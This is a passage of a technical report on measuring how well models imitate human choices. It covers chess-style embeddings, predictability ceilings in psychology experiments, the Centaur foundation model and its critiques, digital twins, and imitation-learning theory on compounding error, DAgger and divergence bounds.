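Matilda describes each player's style with 32 numbers. For players rated above 2500, these numbers improved log loss by 0.41% and left top-1 accuracy at 62.8%. Carlson concludes that style is mostly a preference among reasonable moves, which changes their probabilities but seldom the order of the two most likely moves. Log loss improved more for weak players, by 1.39% for those rated between 1000 and 1250. For new players, the numbers began to help after about two games.

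Style had the largest effect in the opening, where the improvement was 1.35% across the first ten plies. The standard test set omits these moves, which is reasonable for testing how well a model predicts people in positions they have not memorised. But a model that imitates one particular person should also play that person's favourite openings.

Another test reverses the task by having a program identify the player from a set of games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues built such a program in 2021, and according to Monroe and colleagues it can reliably identify a player from just a few games. Players of equal rating therefore differ consistently, and a model given only the rating misses these differences. A researcher could also use the program to test a model that imitates one player, by having the model play complete games and checking whether the program attributes them to her. Unlike move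 matching, this test would not require a human move from the same position, so it would still work in positions that appear in no recorded game. It would not show whether the model plays as well as she does, because the program might identify her from a few characteristic openings alone.

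## Psychology experiments: how predictable people are

Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves. How close this is to the predictability ceiling, the score a perfect model would get, depends on how much the choices of equally strong players vary in the same position. If they always made the same move, the ceiling would be 100%, but if their choices varied a lot, it could be close to 57.1%. Psychologists can measure this ceiling more easily than chess researchers can, because they can put many people in the same situation, or the same person in it twice.

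### Estimating the ceiling

The most direct method is to ask one person the same questions twice. Suppose a man answers a long list of questions with two options each, and a month later he gives the same answer to 68% of them. The ceiling is not necessarily 68%. If he has a preferred option in every question and picks it with probability p each time, his two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so a model that always predicts his preferred option would be right 80% of the time. But he may instead be certain about 36% of the questions and guess on the rest. His answers would again agree on 68% of the questions (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), and then no model could beat 68% on average. For two options and a repeat rate c, the ceiling on top-1 accuracy lies in this range:

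$$c \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

The calculation assumes that a participant's two answers are independent and that he has not changed between them. If he remembers his first answers and repeats them, he looks more predictable than he is. If he has learned something between answers, he looks less predictable, even though a model given that information might have predicted the change.

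Researchers can also compare different people in the same situation by splitting them at random into two halves and checking how well one half's average answers predict the other's. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, 238 people judged who was likely to win 121 board games, almost all new to them, before playing any. The study's model, which simulates a few quick games and looks only one move ahead, explained 81% of the variance in the average judgments. The split-half estimate of the most any model could explain was 82%.

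The model may have had more room to improve than these two numbers suggest. Both halves of the data contain noise, but a perfect model's predictions would not, so they would correlate more strongly with either half than the halves do with each other. If the correlation between the halves is r, a perfect model would explain a share r of the variance in one half, rather than r². If the 82% is a squared correlation, r is about 0.91, and a perfect model would explain at least 91% of the variance.

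Comparing people also assumes they are interchangeable, so the resulting ceiling applies to a model given only the situation. It can be exceeded by a model that also has information about the individual.

Ties complicate the ceiling on how well a model can predict people's moves. Suppose everyone opens noughts and crosses in a corner, chosen at random. A model that must name one square can match only 25% of these openings. A model that gives all four corners the same probability, higher than that of any other square, always ranks the person's corner joint first, so it scores 100% if ties count as hits. A model that gives all nine squares the same probability also scores 100%, but with nine tied moves instead of four. The new-games study reports the number of tied moves alongside top-1 accuracy, so readers can distinguish the two models.

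When situations never repeat exactly, researchers can fit increasingly flexible models until the score stops improving. The best score is an estimate of the ceiling on predictability, but it shows only that people are at least that predictable. The estimate will be too low if the models lack relevant information or enough data to learn from it. In chess, Maia-3 became more accurate when it received earlier positions, so a researcher who tested only models without them would have underestimated the ceiling.

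### Unpredictable choices in the Horizon Task

In *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), Luo, Xiong and colleagues fitted increasingly flexible models to the Horizon Task, a game with two slot machines. Each machine gives between 1 and 100 points, and one gives more on average. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, which controls how much each player knows about the machines. The player then makes one free choice in a short game or six in a long one. In a long game, trying the machine that looks worse can be worthwhile because the player can use what she learns in later choices. The study pooled data from 1,392 participants and 1,270,695 trials, and mostly predicted the first free choice.

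People's first free choices vary more in long games. The traditional model has three parameters: the value a person places on information, a preference for the left or right machine, and noise. The model treats whatever the first two cannot explain as noise, so a hidden pattern in people's choices would look random. Luo and colleagues tested whether neural networks could find such a pattern.

The networks did fit better. When they knew which participant was playing, their log loss was between 0.426 and 0.477, compared with 0.543 for the traditional model. But long games stayed harder to predict:

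| Model | Accuracy, short games | Accuracy, long games |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, same parameters for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Neural networks, player unknown | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Traditional, fitted to each player | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Neural networks, player known | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Traditional, first game only | 88.1% | 76.7% |
| Neural networks, first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| Neural networks with memory of earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% |

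The networks were no more accurate than a three-parameter formula when the player was unknown. When the player was known, they were about two points more accurate than the traditional model in both short and long games, so the six-point gap between short and long games remained. The networks should have gained more in long games if the extra variability there were only a pattern too complicated for the traditional model.

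Two of the checks are weaker. Luo and colleagues used each participant's first game to rule out the effects of practice. The networks' gap was smaller than the traditional model's in these games, but only because the networks predicted the short games worse. The test set also had only about 139 first games, a tenth of the total. If half of them were short, the margin of error on each accuracy would be about nine points either way. The other check used networks with memory to test whether earlier games influence later ones, but these networks carried over only the dictated choices and their payoffs, not the player's earlier free choices.

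Wang and colleagues had earlier given people identical Horizon Task games twice. Luo and colleagues report that some of the variability was consistent across the repetitions, but a substantial part remained unexplained. The games in between, or a gradual change of strategy, could still affect choices in the repeated game, so Luo and colleagues turned to flexible models.

The paper's abstract concludes that random exploration "truly is substantially random", but its discussion accepts that the gap does not by itself establish irreducible randomness. The networks had no data on where a player was looking, whether she was fidgeting, or how bored she was. Any of these could completely determine a choice and still look like noise when it isn't recorded, just as a computer's random numbers look random to anyone who does not know the formula and its starting value. The study does show that a more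 flexible model of the same data is unlikely to predict long games as well as short ones, so recording more about the players is probably a better way to improve the score.

### Centaur and its 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur, a single model to predict human choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They first transcribed 160 psychology experiments into a plain-text dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each text records one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what happened in each trial and what the person chose. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict only the words that recorded a human choice. Fine-tuning added only 0.15% to the model's parameters.

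For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for a collection of cognitive models, each designed for one kind of task. A log loss of 0.44 means the model typically assigned a 64% probability to the person's choice (e^−0.44), and 0.56 means 57%.

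Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment, but the results table in the preprint (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024, *Centaur*) lists two exceptions. The cognitive model did slightly better on a task on judging grammar, and it scored 0.36 against Centaur's 0.40 on the Horizon Task (lower is better).

The comparison also favours Centaur in one respect. Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each participant, but here each model had to use the same parameters for everyone. Centaur could read the participant's earlier choices and adapt to them.

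Binz and colleagues also held out whole experiments, which is a stricter test:

| Held-out experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | A story about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | Three options instead of the Horizon Task's two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

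Centaur had the lowest log loss every time. On Maggie's farm, guessing with equal probability among the three options scores 1.10, and the cognitive model, with parameters fitted to the Horizon Task, was hardly better. Centaur's large lead over that model is therefore less impressive than it looks, and Llama is the more useful comparison.

None of these scores shows how close Centaur comes to the ceiling. In most Psych-101 experiments, people make a sequence of choices that each depend on earlier ones, so two people rarely face the same situation. The preprint therefore estimates a ceiling for only two experiments, one on choosing between gambles and the other on choosing between money now and more money later. Centaur substantially exceeded the ceiling in both.

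That is possible because the estimate treats each answer separately, while Centaur's input includes the same person's earlier answers. Someone who has just taken the smaller, earlier payment ten times in a row will probably take it again. When the researchers had Centaur predict each answer without the others, it reached only about half of the estimated ceiling, about the same as the cognitive models, so its advantage on these two tasks came from the person's earlier answers.

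### Letting Centaur make the choices

Predicting the next choice in a person's record is an open-loop test. Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur with its own earlier choices in the text instead of a person's. They call this "open-loop" simulation, but in this report's terms it is closed-loop evaluation.

In the Horizon Task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. The researchers had decided to treat average scores within 3 points of each other as equivalent, and Centaur passed this test. The margin is generous, since the standard deviation among people was only 2.9 points. Centaur also sought information to a similar degree as people. In the two-step task, where some people plan ahead and others repeat choices that were rewarded, Centaur's runs included both kinds of behaviour and mixtures of them.

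Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, repeated the Horizon Task simulation and reached a less favourable conclusion. They measured how often Centaur chose the better machine at each point in the game. People choose it less often when they have more choices left, and more often as a long game goes on. Centaur's choices did not show either pattern to a comparable degree. The two findings are compatible because a player can earn a normal total without changing strategy when people do.

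They also tested a game in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama did. But when it played on its own, it adapted to the swap less than Llama, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that had become worse. The recorded choices came from a simple learning model, not from people, so this test shows a gap between Centaur's predictions and its behaviour but does not directly measure how closely it resembles humans. In a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialised model was better than Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at reproducing their behaviour.

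For the swapping game, Namazova and colleagues also fitted a rule that usually repeats the previous choice. Like the similar rule for the cyclist, it predicted recorded choices fairly well but tended to get stuck when the previous choices were its own. Centaur is far more complicated, but its runs look similar when it gets stuck.

The news article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports an even larger discrepancy, found by Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Yet on the digit-memory task in Psych-101, which used lists of the usual length, Centaur predicted held-out participants better than the cognitive model did, with a log loss of 0.55 compared with 0.94.

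### What Centaur's predictions rely on

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses its instructions. They took the four tasks on which it predicts people best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the participants' button presses, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the tasks.

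Liu and Ding's results only partly support their conclusion that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate buttons. With the instructions removed, the text still describes each trial and its payoff, so a reader could often guess the task. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it does use some of what they removed. If people do have button-pressing habits, a model that uses them is predicting people correctly. Relying on those habits becomes a problem when a researcher wants to know how people would respond to new instructions, because a model that does not respond to an instruction to press J may not respond to other changes either.

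Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur offers no mechanisms of thought, and so leads at best to a unified model of behaviour. Namazova and colleagues answer that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Binz and colleagues themselves describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step.

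They also show how that might work, using Centaur to estimate the ceiling. In one experiment, people chose between two products using four expert ratings. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert's opinion to break ties. On a score where lower is better, a model based on this rule got 181.7 and Centaur got 72.5, so the rule missed a predictable part of people's choices. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and found that people sometimes follow the best expert even without a tie. A revised model that blends the two strategies scored 71.7, so it was as accurate as Centaur, but a person can understand how it works.

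### The commonest answer and the spread of answers

Centaur's scores come from log loss, which rewards correct probabilities. Other measures reward a model for giving the most common answer, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of models. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared eight language models with ten decision models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text.

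One of their measures is a win rate, which compares one answer drawn from the model with one drawn from a person. The model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. At the fork where 60% of cyclists go left, a model that always goes left wins 40% of the time, whenever the person drawn went right. A model with the true 60/40 split wins only 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), as would another group of real cyclists. A model can therefore get a higher win rate than real people by always giving the most common answer.

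Their other measures compare the whole distribution of answers. For answers on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. It is zero for a perfect match.

The measures disagreed most in economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Every language model had a higher win rate than the four leading decision models, and several had a higher win rate than people. But in 79 of 80 comparisons, the leading decision models were significantly closer to the human distribution. The language models gave typical answers too often. The distance results call for some caution, because people's answers in some games were so varied that giving every answer the same probability also scored well.

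In a survey about household spending, the leading decision models matched the spread of answers better than every language model, but neither group was consistently ahead on the win rate. In a third experiment, job applicants chose between a standard job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, people shifted gradually from one job to the other. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual shift, whereas the language models tended to switch abruptly at one wage. Neither group reproduced careless answers, since an estimated 25% to 30% of the applicants chose at random, compared with less than 10% for nearly all the models. The human data were public before the developers trained the models, so the models may have been trained on some of the results.

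### Digital twins and normalised accuracy

Some researchers want to imitate one person instead of a population. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand people and gave each interview to a language model, which answered surveys as that person. Such a model is now often called a digital twin. People changed some of their answers when they took the survey again two weeks later, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the person's consistency. This ratio averaged 85% on a standard social survey.

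Dividing by consistency is better than ignoring it, because a twin shouldn't have to predict answers that the person wouldn't repeat. But scores on this scale can exceed 100%. The man who repeats 68% of his answers might be predictable 80% of the time, and a perfect twin would then score 118%. The ratio also includes whatever accuracy a trivial policy would achieve, so it needs a baseline as much as raw accuracy does.

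*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports such baselines for another set of twins. Its accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, and random answers scored 0.629. Twins given detailed information about each person scored 0.748, while models given only demographics, such as age or sex, scored 0.746. The difference was not statistically significant. With random answers as the baseline and 1 as the ideal, the skill score is 0.32 for both.

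The detailed twins could therefore have reached almost all of their accuracy by predicting what people of the same background tend to say. *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which digital twins still failed to replicate the views of the people they imitated.

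## A policy that is right 99% of the time and still fails

Centaur predicted recorded choices well, but it got stuck in the swapping game when the earlier choices in its input were its own. Theorists have worked out how large this gap between predicting choices and making them can become, and when a good held-out score rules it out. Their results rest on different assumptions about the demonstrator, the actions and the data, which is why they seem to contradict each other.

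### The ditch

Suppose a cloned policy rides a bicycle along a path beside a ditch. At each step on the path, it does what the demonstrator would do with probability 0.99 and steers into the ditch with probability 0.01. The demonstrator never rode into the ditch, so the recordings contain no example of getting out, and the policy stays there until the ride ends. After h steps it is still on the path with probability 0.99^h, so the expected number of steps in the ditch during a ride of H steps is

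$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(1-0.99^{h}\right)$$

For H = 100, the policy spends an average of 37.2 steps in the ditch, and 63% of rides end there. If a passer-by put the bicycle back on the path after every mistake, the average would be about one step. The table also includes a policy that has a one-in-five chance of climbing out at each step.

| Steps in the ride | Mistakes undone at once | One-in-five chance of climbing out | No way out |
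|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 47 | 901 |

Held-out accuracy is 99% throughout the table, because no recorded state lies in the ditch.

When mistakes are rare and permanent, the time in the ditch grows roughly with the square of the ride's length. With an error rate of 0.1%, that time rises from 0.055 steps in a 10-step ride to 4.9 steps in a 100-step ride, or 89 times as much. A longer ride has more chances for a mistake, and each mistake also leads to more time in the ditch.

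### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this is the worst case. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and the policy's average error rate on recorded states is ε, its total cost over H steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most H²ε.

The reasoning is short. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the policy's error rate at step h of the recorded rides. Until its first error, the policy does exactly what the demonstrator does. If that error comes at step h, the worst that can follow is a cost of 1 for each of the H − h + 1 steps that remain. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

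$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h\,(H-h+1)\;\le\; H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h \;=\; H^2\varepsilon$$

In the ditch example, the policy loses 37 steps, below the bound of 100, because its errors are spread over the whole ride and late errors lose few steps. The bound is exact when all the errors come at the start. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) report in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that Ross and Bagnell had an example of this kind, in which the policy fails completely with probability εH.

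Janson (2024) works through a three-state version in the Harvard lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*. Every ride starts at a junction between a road, which earns one point per step from then on, and a dead end, which earns nothing. The demonstrator always takes the road. The cloned policy takes the dead end with probability Hε and makes no mistakes on the road. Its error rate, averaged over the H recorded states of a ride, is Hε/H = ε, and its expected loss is εH(H − 1) points.

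With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the policy takes the wrong turning in 10% of rides and loses 9.9 of the 99 available points. With an error rate of 1%, it takes the wrong turning in every ride and never succeeds, but an evaluator would still report a top-1 accuracy of 99% because the policy matches the demonstrator in 99 out of 100 recorded states.

Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen for a milder case, in which a program predicts each symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones from the symbol before it. One mistake makes every later prediction wrong until a second mistake cancels it. A program that gets 1% of predictions wrong on recorded sequences then gets about 29 out of 100 wrong when it reads its own output.

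### Whether anyone could recover

How long a mistake lasts matters as much as how often it happens. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right after it. If the demonstrator needs five steps to get out of the ditch, u is 5, and if nobody can get out, u is about H. Their second bound on the extra cost is uHε, which grows only linearly with the length of the ride as long as u stays small. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) makes the same point by treating H as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can still do harm.

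A held-out score cannot be used directly as ε in this second bound, because ε is the error rate on policy-induced states. Also, u describes the demonstrator's ability to recover, which the policy may not have learned at all. Ross and colleagues saw this when they cloned a planning program that plays Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle because no recording showed a jump from there, although the planner could easily have jumped free.

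In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe a middle case, in which the demonstrator visits every state that the policy visits, but less often. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, of the policy's visit frequency to the demonstrator's. The extra cost is then at most HCuε. If the demonstrator rides near the kerb in 1% of seconds and the policy in 5%, C is at least 5, and mistakes near the kerb count five times as much in the rollout as in the held-out score. They propose correcting for this by running the policy in a simulator to see where it goes, then giving the recorded states from those places more weight in training, which works only if such recordings exist.

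### Asking the demonstrator about the policy's own states

Where they do not exist, one can collect them. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and log the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would do in each of those states. The policy keeps control, so her answers go into the data but do not steer.
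4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and return to step 2.

If the policy drifts towards the ditch, the next round of data shows how to steer away from it. In early rounds, the demonstrator can also take control for a random share of the steps, so a poor first policy does not fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A simple linear policy learned to imitate a person's steering from 25 × 19 pixel images. According to Bagnell, the policy trained by plain cloning fell off the track three or four times a lap, although its error on held-out data was close to its training error. More demonstration laps did not help, because they all looked alike. With about 1,000 new labels per round, the policy trained with DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and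 never fell after 15.

DAgger's benefit depends on how much the policy's actions change its next inputs. Ross and colleagues had a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its prediction for the previous letter as one input. Training on the correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain was small because a wrong prediction changed only a small part of the next input, so errors compounded little.

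The theory behind DAgger allows for failure. According to Bagnell, either the growing collection of states becomes too varied for any candidate policy to fit, or at least one of the policies from the successive rounds makes only about Hε errors. The proof covers simple learners such as linear models, though Bagnell reports that the method also works well with other learners.

An evaluator could also use DAgger's labels as test data, keeping some out of training to measure accuracy on policy-induced states. But the labels take a lot of human effort to collect. They also have a real weakness as a test of likeness to people, because a person who names a steering angle without feeling the car respond may not name the one she would choose at the wheel.

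### Why recorded states can be enough

The quadratic bound starts from an error rate, but starting from probabilities makes it possible to learn much more about rollouts from recorded states.

A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of states and actions in a ride. Its probability under a policy π is a product of two kinds of terms, the policy's choices and the world's responses:

$$P^{\pi}(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$$

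The world responds to a given action in the same way whoever takes it. When one divides the probability of a ride under the demonstrator's policy π* by its probability under π, the world's terms cancel:

$$\frac{P^{\pi^*}(\tau)}{P^{\pi}(\tau)}=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, is the average logarithm of such a ratio, with the average taken over what the demonstrator does. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

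$$\mathrm{KL}\left(P^{\pi^*}\,\|\,P^{\pi}\right)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi^*}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\Big]$$

The left side compares complete rides by the person with complete rides by the policy. The right side uses only states that the person reached. It can leave out the unfamiliar states that the policy reaches because the policy must first take an unusual action in a familiar state to get there, and the sum already includes that action.

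Pinsker's inequality converts the divergence into a statement about results. For any outcome f scored between 0 and 1, such as whether the bicycle arrives,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P^{\pi^*}\,\|\,P^{\pi}\right)}$$

A divergence of 0.001 nats per step adds up to 0.1 over 100 steps, so the two averages of f can differ by at most √0.05, or about 0.22. If the demonstrator arrives in 95% of her rides, the policy arrives in at least 72%. The bound also applies to how closely the policy resembles her, since f could instead record whether an observer believes the ride is hers.

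The ditch example is consistent with this result. A policy that gives the right action a probability of 0.99 diverges from a consistent demonstrator by −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats per step. Over 100 steps the total is 1.0 nats, for which the result allows a difference of up to 0.71. The actual difference is 0.63. The policy's divergence was therefore not small, even though its accuracy was high. At Janson's junction, the policy that goes wrong in 10% of rides has an average divergence of about 0.001 nats per step, while the policy that always goes wrong has an infinite divergence despite being 99% accurate.

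A small divergence guarantees that the rides go similarly, but a large one does not mean that the policy fails. For example, the policy that sends every cyclist left at the fork has an infinite divergence from the crowd, but the cyclists still reach the office.

### Why log loss does not reveal the divergence

Held-out log loss is the sum of two quantities, the divergence and the randomness of the people themselves:

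$$\text{log loss}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln\pi^*(a\mid s)\right]}_{\text{human randomness}}+\;\text{average divergence per step}$$

At the fork where 60% of cyclists go left, a log loss of 0.673 nats means a divergence of zero, but only someone who knows the true split can tell that the divergence is zero. If a researcher estimates the split from 100 cyclists, the estimate of the randomness term has a standard error of about 0.02 nats. This is twenty times the divergence of 0.001 that the bound needed in the example above, and in most states a researcher can observe far fewer than 100 people.

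Without an estimate of human randomness, the log loss gives only an upper bound on the divergence, provided the actions are discrete. This bound is rarely useful. Centaur's average log loss was 0.44 nats per choice, and if the divergence were that large, Pinsker's inequality would not limit how much the model's behavior could differ from people's after five choices.

Comparisons between models are more informative, because human randomness adds the same amount to both log losses and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Llama's log loss on the same choices was 0.58, so its divergence from people was 0.14 nats per choice greater than Centaur's. Centaur's own divergence could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.44.

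### When more demonstrations are enough

Foster, Block and Misra used the link between recorded states and whole rides to prove a guarantee about training. They assume that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, that the recordings are complete and independent episodes, and that training minimises log loss. They compare the probabilities that the demonstrator's policy and the learned policy assign to whole rides, using the squared Hellinger distance. This is the sum over all trajectories of (√p − √q)², where p and q are a trajectory's probabilities under the two policies.

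Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the central result. With n demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\right)\;\le\;\frac{2\ln\left(|\Pi|/\delta\right)}{n}$$

The horizon H does not appear on the right side. Log loss adds up over a whole ride, so a candidate whose rides differ noticeably from the demonstrator's assigns the recorded rides a lower probability, however many steps the rides have. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the right side is 0.034.

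If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, the squared distance itself limits the difference in any outcome scored from 0 to 1. In this example, the policy would therefore arrive at most 3.4 percentage points less often than the demonstrator. The result is independent of H only if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, since separate parameters would make the number of candidate policies grow with H. The total reward must also have a fixed maximum. If every step can earn a point, the possible loss grows in proportion to H, which is still much slower than H². Foster and colleagues also show that interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this in general without further assumptions.

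The fast rate does not apply to demonstrators whose choices vary. The general limit is then the distance rather than its square, or 0.18 in the example, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows why with a demonstrator who picks the better of two permanent branches 90% of the time and a clone that picks it 85% of the time. The divergence at that choice is only 0.011 nats, yet the outcome differs by 5 percentage points. With a perfectly consistent demonstrator, the same divergence could have changed the outcome by at most 1.1 points. Small divergences are harder to detect, so ruling them out takes more recordings. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, the penalty depends on how much the random choices affect the result, so there is none at a fork where both paths lead to the office equally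 fast.

In one experiment with Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, Foster and colleagues found that the distance between trajectories tracked the reward cloned policies earned better than the mean squared error of their actions did. This supports the theory, but the demonstrator was a trained network, so the researchers could read its probabilities directly, which nobody can do with a person. Spencer and colleagues had also warned that the benchmarks common in the field are too easy to expose compounding error. In their tests, plain cloning solved these benchmarks whenever the policy was flexible enough.

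### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The previous argument relies on the policy giving a sizeable probability to the exact action the person took. This fails for a steering angle. If the demonstrator always steers to 3.000° in some state and the policy always steers to 3.001°, they never take the same action, and the divergence is infinite.

The guarantee is somewhat stronger when the person's own choices vary more. Suppose a person's angle varies around an average with a standard deviation of σ, and the policy has the same spread but an average that is off by d. The divergence is then d²/(2σ²). With a σ of 1° and an error of 0.1°, it is 0.005 nats per step, and over 100 steps Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation distance of up to 0.5. If the person is steadier, with a σ of 0.1°, the same error gives 0.5 nats per step and no useful guarantee over 100 steps.

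*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that there are tasks in which every simple policy has a rollout error exponentially larger, in H, than the error achievable on recorded states. "Simple" here means smooth, reacting only to the current state, and with no randomness except noise that is the same everywhere. This happens even though disturbances in these tasks die out quickly by themselves and the demonstrators act smoothly and predictably. The proof shows that the problem is not just a weakness of the mathematics, and it applies to every training method that uses only the recordings.

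A small calculation shows the mechanism. Let x be the bicycle's distance from the middle of the path, and suppose that each step it changes according to

$$x_{h+1}=0.9\,x_h+a_h$$

Without any steering, the bicycle drifts back to the middle. The demonstrator brings it back faster by steering with a = −0.5x, where x is the deviation from the middle. She steers so well that x is only about 0.1 mm in the recordings. The cloned policy has learned the wrong reaction, a = +0.2x. Its action error on recorded states is 0.07 mm, too small to notice, but in a rollout each step multiplies x by 1.1, so a deviation of 0.1 mm grows to 1.4 m after 100 steps.

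Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no training algorithm can always find the right reaction. They describe two worlds, each with its own demonstrator, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which one it is in. A reaction that keeps the system stable in one world makes it unstable in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. In their simulation of such a task, applying no control led to smaller errors in the long run than any of the learned policies.

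### What action chunking and wider data repair

The proof does not rule out less simple policies. One alternative is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before observing the state again. In the bicycle example, the recorded deviations fade within a few steps, so a chunk of eight predicted corrections fades too. Suppose each correction still has the wrong sign, at +0.2 times the deviation the demonstrator would have had by then. The bicycle still tends to return to the middle on its own, and after eight steps the deviation is 60% of its original size, whereas eight separate decisions would have more than doubled it. The policy makes the same kind of mistake in both cases, but with chunking the mistake affects its input only once every eight steps.

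Simchowitz and colleagues found this pattern in their simulation. Errors compounded badly under ordinary cloning with squared error. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, did better, and diffusion policies with chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Roboticists usually justify diffusion policies by saying they can represent several ways of doing a task, but here the demonstrator had only one. With chunking, the policy cannot react to anything that happens during a chunk. Chunking also depends on a world that is stable on its own. If small disturbances grow by themselves, as when balancing a broom on one's palm, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method that learns only from recordings can always avoid exponential compounding.

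The other repair is to change the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out and the demonstrator's corrections keep the system stable. In the example, suppose the demonstrator had deliberately wandered up to 20 cm from the middle and steered back. The wrong reaction would then produce an action error of 14 cm at the edge of that range. Training would correct this error, or it would show up in the held-out score. Exploratory data therefore improve the policy and make its score more trustworthy.

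### When no candidate matches the person

Foster and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. Bagnell considers this assumption far too strict for practical learning. When the demonstrator's policy is not among the candidates, which is called misspecification, log loss can pick the wrong one.

Suppose only two candidates are available. Candidate A copies the demonstrator perfectly in 999 rides out of 1,000. In the remaining ride, the demonstrator carries a parcel and cycles differently, and A gives each of her actions a probability of 1%. Candidate B gives the right action a probability of 99.6% at every step of every ride and steers into the ditch the other 0.4% of the time. B scores better on log loss, averaging 0.0040 nats per step to A's 0.0046. But over 100 steps, B ends in the ditch in 33% of rides, while A goes wrong in at most one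 ride in 1,000.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this effect can grow with the horizon, H. Even if some candidate's squared distance from the demonstrator's rides is only ε², training with log loss can select one whose squared distance is on the order of Hε². Any method that sums a separate loss for each step, including interactive methods, has the same limitation. An estimator that compares whole trajectories avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute.

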